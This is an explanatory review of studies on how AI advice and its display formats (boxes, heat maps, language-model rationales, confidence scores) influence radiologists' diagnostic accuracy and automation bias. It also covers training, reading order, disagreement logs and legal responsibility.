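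RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two displays for AI diagnoses, one with a box and one with a comparison image. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each doctor looked at eight chest x-rays. After viewing each one, the doctor saw a simulated AI's diagnosis in one of the two displays and could accept, change or reject it. Two of the AI's eight diagnoses were wrong.

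| Measure | Boxes | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Correct advice was more useful when a box marked the finding on the image. The largest gain was on an x-ray of a broken rib, which 64% of doctors diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a comparison image. A fracture can be a thin line that is easy to miss but easy to confirm once pointed out.

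When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the answers were wrong with either kind of explanation. The small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. If every reading were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 11 percentage points worse with boxes to 6 percentage points better.

Taken at face value, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong, so they would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than three-quarters of the time. Even if the true loss were 11 points, the AI would have to be wrong in about 40% of cases to cancel the gain. Boxes are therefore the better choice of the two for average accuracy, but there is no sign that they protect radiologists from the AI's mistakes.

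Prinster and colleagues also combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification. Doctors who saw boxes scored higher on it, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes may encourage overreliance. But a box also makes checking faster, because the reader doesn't have to search for the abnormality. Quick agreement may therefore reflect faster checking rather than overreliance, though that explanation is less convincing when the advice is wrong.

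The simulated AI also displayed a randomly chosen confidence level between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the displayed confidence was low, while the other doctors did so only if it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially swayed the other doctors. The boxes were also tighter when confidence was high, so the study can't separate the effect of the number from that of the box.

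Everyone in this experiment saw advice with an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 222 doctors diagnoses for chest x-rays, with or without marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7% (p = 0.042), bringing them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' own gain of 3.4% was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), though they too seemed to benefit a good deal on the hardest x-ray. The two gains are too close to establish that marks help non-radiologists more.

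All of the advice in that experiment was correct. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the x-ray would have had a perfect score, so the result doesn't show whether doctors checked the advice better or were just more willing to believe it.

### Heat maps and altered BI-RADS categories

A study of six breast radiologists by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan offers more encouraging evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI, and with AI plus a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. For 30% of the 200, the researchers secretly shifted the AI's suggested category by one step, making it wrong but plausible.

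For some of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, and for the others they saw it after making a first reading.

| Error | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion shown first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Abandoned a right first answer for a wrong suggestion | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The heat maps seem to have roughly halved how often both groups of readers followed wrong suggestions shown first. The two least experienced readers followed them in 41.7% of cases without heat maps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced readers did so in 30.0% of cases without the maps and still did so in about one in six altered cases with them.

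The true benefit may be smaller, because the readers apparently always got the heat maps in the third round, after seeing the same mammograms twice and spending a whole round with an unreliable AI. The study's statistical model also gives a weaker effect than the raw counts. Its odds ratio of 0.56 for the first error would lower the error rate from 36% to about 24%, a fall of a third instead of a half.

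A more basic problem is that the experiment may show only that heat maps help readers notice when a program's output has been mislabelled, which is much easier than noticing when the program has misread the image. The researchers created the errors by changing the suggested category, but they seem to have left the heat map as the program produced it. A reader might then see a suspicious category next to a map that highlighted nothing suspicious, and the mismatch would be a useful clue. When real software mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, the category and the map come from the same faulty analysis, so the map will probably highlight the shadow.

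### Persuasive reasons from a language model

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a diagnosis in words. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul gave ten readers explained diagnoses for 100 chest cases, including x-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. The diagnoses came from GPT-5, which was right on 76% of cases, or GPT-4o, which was right on 27%.

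The researchers scored the quality of each written rationale. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, better rationales would change those rates to about 16% and 42%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in the front of her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and supported this with an accurate-sounding description of the scan that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis. After reading the model's explanation, they switched to the right one, a fungal infection, so all five were correct.

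Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. The link between the quality of rationales and readers' mistakes is less certain, because Song and colleagues did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A model can probably write a better rationale for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis is close to the correct one, and readers would find such cases hard anyway.

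AuntMinnie also credits radiologists' written descriptions of the images with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. But GPT-4o received the images and GPT-5 received the descriptions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of changing the model. A radiologist who can write down the key findings has also already done much of the diagnosis.

### When does an explanation help a reader check?

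An explanation helps radiologists check the AI's answer if it makes right answers look right and wrong answers look wrong. One that makes every answer more convincing doesn't help them check, but it may still raise average accuracy, because most of the AI's answers are right, while making its errors harder to catch. Researchers can tell the two kinds of explanation apart only if they include wrong advice in their studies and report the results for it separately.

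Checking the AI's output is more practical for some tasks than for others. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis because a doctor can easily inspect a marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis fits the cases of the broken rib and the chest-wall lump. For the rib, readers could look in the box and see whether a fracture was visible. For the lump, readers could confirm that it looked as the model described, but that description fitted both the model's diagnosis and the correct one, a different kind of tumour.

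*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is a study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread. According to its interviews, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual tumours but not the reasoning that led from those tumours to a stage. An explanation can therefore make one step easy to check without revealing an error in another.

Heat maps are usually approximations produced by a second calculation after the prediction, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory maps for the same prediction. A map that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence that the program used sensible features.

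None of this helps with a cancer the AI leaves unmarked, because there is no mark to explain. In Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study, readers did much worse with AI on these cancers.

Many studies of AI explanations measure whether doctors say they trust the AI more. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a review, linked explanations to higher trust in four of seven medical-imaging studies. More trust helps only if doctors had trusted the AI too little, and it makes matters worse for those who already followed its mistakes.

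### The display that readers liked best

Doctors' opinions are also a poor guide to which display works. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), ten radiologists, two of them trainees, looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest x-rays. Tissue samples had confirmed a nodule or mass in 81 cases, and CT had confirmed that the other 59 were normal.

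| What the AI displayed | Readers' AUC | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | p < 0.001 |
| Text and a confidence score | 0.77 | p = 0.46 |
| Text, a confidence score and marks on the image | 0.80 | p = 0.66 |

Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the fullest display, but only the plainest measurably improved their performance. Doctors' opinions also didn't match their performance in Prinster and colleagues' experiment. Boxes made them faster and, when the AI's advice was right, more accurate, but they did not rate the AI as significantly more useful with boxes.

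The results don't quite establish that scores and marks distract readers. The AUC fell by 0.05 with text and a score, as much as it rose with text alone, but the fall was not statistically significant. Readers' results must have varied much more with the score, and perhaps a few readers did very badly. Tang and colleagues also compared each display with reading without AI, not with the other displays. A hospital choosing software should therefore test the display on its own readers, including on cases that the AI gets wrong.

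Two findings give some reason to doubt the common proposal that AI tools show the probability of each output. Adding a score did not help Tang and colleagues' readers, and Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. After the experiment with wrong BI-RADS categories, Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that showing probabilities could reduce automation bias. They should warn readers when the AI is unsure.

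### Does it help to read the image first?

Second-reader use keeps the first search free of the AI's marks, and the radiologist still practises the whole task.

Reading the images before seeing the AI's suggestion does not protect a radiologist's final decision. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed 36.1% of wrong suggestions when they saw them before making their own judgement, and abandoned a right answer in 33.9% of cases when they saw them afterwards. The difference could easily be due to chance.

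The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The first includes mistakes that the readers would have made without AI. The second is the number of right answers they gave up divided by all 180 cases, including those they had first got wrong. If they were initially right on 86% of these cases, their unaided accuracy on the unaltered ones, they gave up about 39% of their right answers. So this experiment offers no evidence that reading first protects against a wrong suggestion.

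In other studies, too, a first look was not enough to protect doctors' judgement. In Prinster and colleagues' study, all the doctors viewed the x-ray before the advice, though they did not have to commit to a diagnosis. In Lee and colleagues' study, readers first recorded a full answer, but still changed it in about 60% of the cases in which the weaker program gave a different one.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI output might help more with cancers that the AI misses, because a reader who has already marked a tumour must withdraw it, which should be harder than never noticing it. A stricter rule would let readers add findings after seeing the AI output, but not withdraw one just because the AI had left it unmarked. The 3-centimetre tumour that one of Lee and colleagues' radiologists marked and then dismissed would have stayed marked under this rule, but so would false alarms that the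 AI could have helped remove. None of these experiments tested the rule.

Few studies directly compare reading a scan before seeing the AI's output with reading the two together. The review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* covers eight studies of AI-assisted reading in CT lung screening, only one of which used AI as a second reader, after the radiologist's own reading. With concurrent use, radiologists found more of the nodules that needed follow-up (by 5 to 13 percentage points), but also wrongly flagged more people who had no such nodules (by 3 to 6 points). Those figures don't show how the results would have differed if radiologists had read the scans before seeing the AI's output.

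The main drawback of reading first is the extra time, because the radiologist does a complete unaided reading and then examines the AI output as well. Doctors in Prinster and colleagues' study spent around 20 seconds on the advice for each x-ray. An extra 20 seconds per mammogram would add about 28 hours a year for a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms annually, although a glance at an unmarked mammogram should take less than 20 seconds.

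Concurrent use can save time, as it did for three of the five Munich readers. But in at least one large chest x-ray study, the saving came from images that the AI had classified as normal. Reading each image before seeing the AI's result should prevent those shorter looks, so a department probably can't get both the full protection of reading first and the full time saving of concurrent use.

The MASAI trial used a compromise in which readers saw the AI's risk score from the start but its marks only at the end. The score could still influence their first search, and the trial did not compare this arrangement with any other way of using the AI.

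### Can training stop doctors following wrong advice?

Doctors who know how AI fails might spot its failures sooner. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

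Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the others could consult advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three patients. About 70% of participants chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
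|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six patients, but the errors occurred in only three. If they did no harm on the other three, the loss on the patients with errors was about twice the average.

Wrong advice still misled doctors in the trial after 20 hours of teaching. As Sánchez points out, this can't show that the teaching failed, because every participant had received it. These doctors lost 14 points when the advice was wrong. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the teaching halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it had no effect.

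A trial of training would randomly assign doctors to be taught or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. It would need to report the results for right and wrong advice separately, because a course that only made doctors suspicious would lead them to reject more of both. For radiologists, the trial should also use images. These doctors worked with written cases and a chat window, which is very different from reading a mammogram with a mark on it.

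Teachers can use an AI's mistakes in lessons. In a trial by Fu and colleagues, residents discussed why an AI had scored the same thyroid nodule differently from different angles, and their unaided scoring improved for a time. The trial measured the residents' own skill, so it doesn't show whether they became better at resisting wrong AI output.

### Pesapane's syllabus for residents

In an essay for AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane argues that courses spend too much time on how AI works and too little on how to work beside it. He would teach residents to:

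- form their own reading before opening the AI output
- ask which patients, equipment and cancer rates the program learned from
- avoid reading a score of 87 as an 87% chance of cancer
- treat a heat map as a reason to look again, never as reassurance
- write a line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them
- notice when they are reading faster than usual
- expect accuracy to differ between hospitals and to change over time
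- say openly in meetings when they disagree with the AI, and why
- answer a patient who asks whether a computer read her mammogram.

This syllabus is an experienced radiologist's opinion, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Most of it is sensible and easy to adopt. The first item, reading the images before seeing the AI's answer, has the least support from his own data. He considers it the easiest protection against anchoring on that answer, but in his experiment readers were misled about as often whether or not they read first. Reading first may still be worth doing for the practice and the record it provides.

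His advice on heat maps is rightly more cautious than his experiment's main result, given how the researchers created the errors. Noticing one's own speed seems hard, since he also says that people can't see automation bias in themselves. Software that already records reading times could monitor it instead.

*Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026) reports a related concern that Annemiek Snoeckx, chair of radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, raised at a 2026 conference. She worries that trainees will confirm the AI's answer and move on, whereas earlier trainees found abnormalities themselves and learned from their errors. She wants teachers to restore that feedback through audits. Her proposal is also untested, but it addresses the lack of confirmed answers that probably kept the French residents from learning.

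### Disagreement logs and unaided tests

A disagreement log would record each case in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, what the radiologist decided and, later, which was right. Pesapane expects a year of entries to show where a program fails in a particular department. Sánchez proposes tracking something simpler, the share of AI recommendations that doctors override, but stresses that nobody has validated it as a measure of safety.

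How often doctors overrule the AI says little by itself about their judgement. If they almost never do, they may be following it blindly, or the AI may be very good. A high rate can be just as misleading. The London arbitrators would have looked obstinate if judged only by how often they disagreed with the AI, but most of the women they cleared did not have cancer.

Adding outcomes to the log solves much but not all of this problem. The log still misses cancers that neither the radiologist nor the AI found, and cases in which the radiologist saw the AI output first and adopted it, because there is no separate opinion to compare. A log therefore works best when the software requires a first reading before it shows the AI output, and when someone later checks cancer registries for the patients whom both had cleared.

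Sánchez also proposes testing doctors without AI at regular intervals, to see whether they have declined from a baseline. This is also untested, and nobody knows how often to test or how small a decline the tests could detect. Hospitals would need to measure the baseline before introducing AI, and many have already introduced it without doing so. British breast screening is better placed than most because it has years of PERFORMS scores.

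Using AI as a second reader, after the radiologist's own first reading, would test the radiologist's unaided skill every day, on real patients and without denying anyone the AI. The first readings could be compared with later outcomes. They might slightly understate a radiologist's ability, because people may try less hard when they know help is coming, but they would show how radiologists read at work, which an occasional examination can't.

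Testing protects a radiologist's skill only if the department acts on poor results, for example by giving the radiologist more practice reading without AI, using cases with confirmed diagnoses. No trial has shown how much practice would be enough.

### Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?

Dratsch also suggested that radiologists would rely on AI less blindly if they felt accountable for their decisions. At the conference where Snoeckx spoke, the Oxford radiologist Fergus Gleeson warned that if something goes wrong, the doctor who acted on an algorithm's output will be responsible, not the company that developed the algorithm. He thought departments would probably have to register which programs they use and what each one is proven to do.

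However, being accountable does not make it clear to a doctor what to do. Sánchez explains that negligence law judges doctors against customary practice, and that medicine has not yet settled on a custom for AI. A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one.

In breast screening, fear of blame probably pushes radiologists towards recalling the patient. A stored AI mark on a tumour that the radiologist dismissed would look damning in court, even if the radiologist had rightly dismissed hundreds of similar marks. If the AI marks nothing but the radiologist has a slight doubt, recalling the patient also seems safer for the radiologist. Radiologists could therefore end up following the AI when it marks something and overruling it when it doesn't. Sánchez considers such defensive testing plausible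 but notes that nobody has measured it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not fit this pattern, but they faced no risk of a lawsuit.

Courts may soon have to consider these questions. In a September 2026 BMJ article cited by Sánchez, Daniel Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to give a better reason than "the AI recommended it". A radiologist who dismisses a mark might write only "unchanged since the last mammogram", which a court or a colleague could check against the old image.
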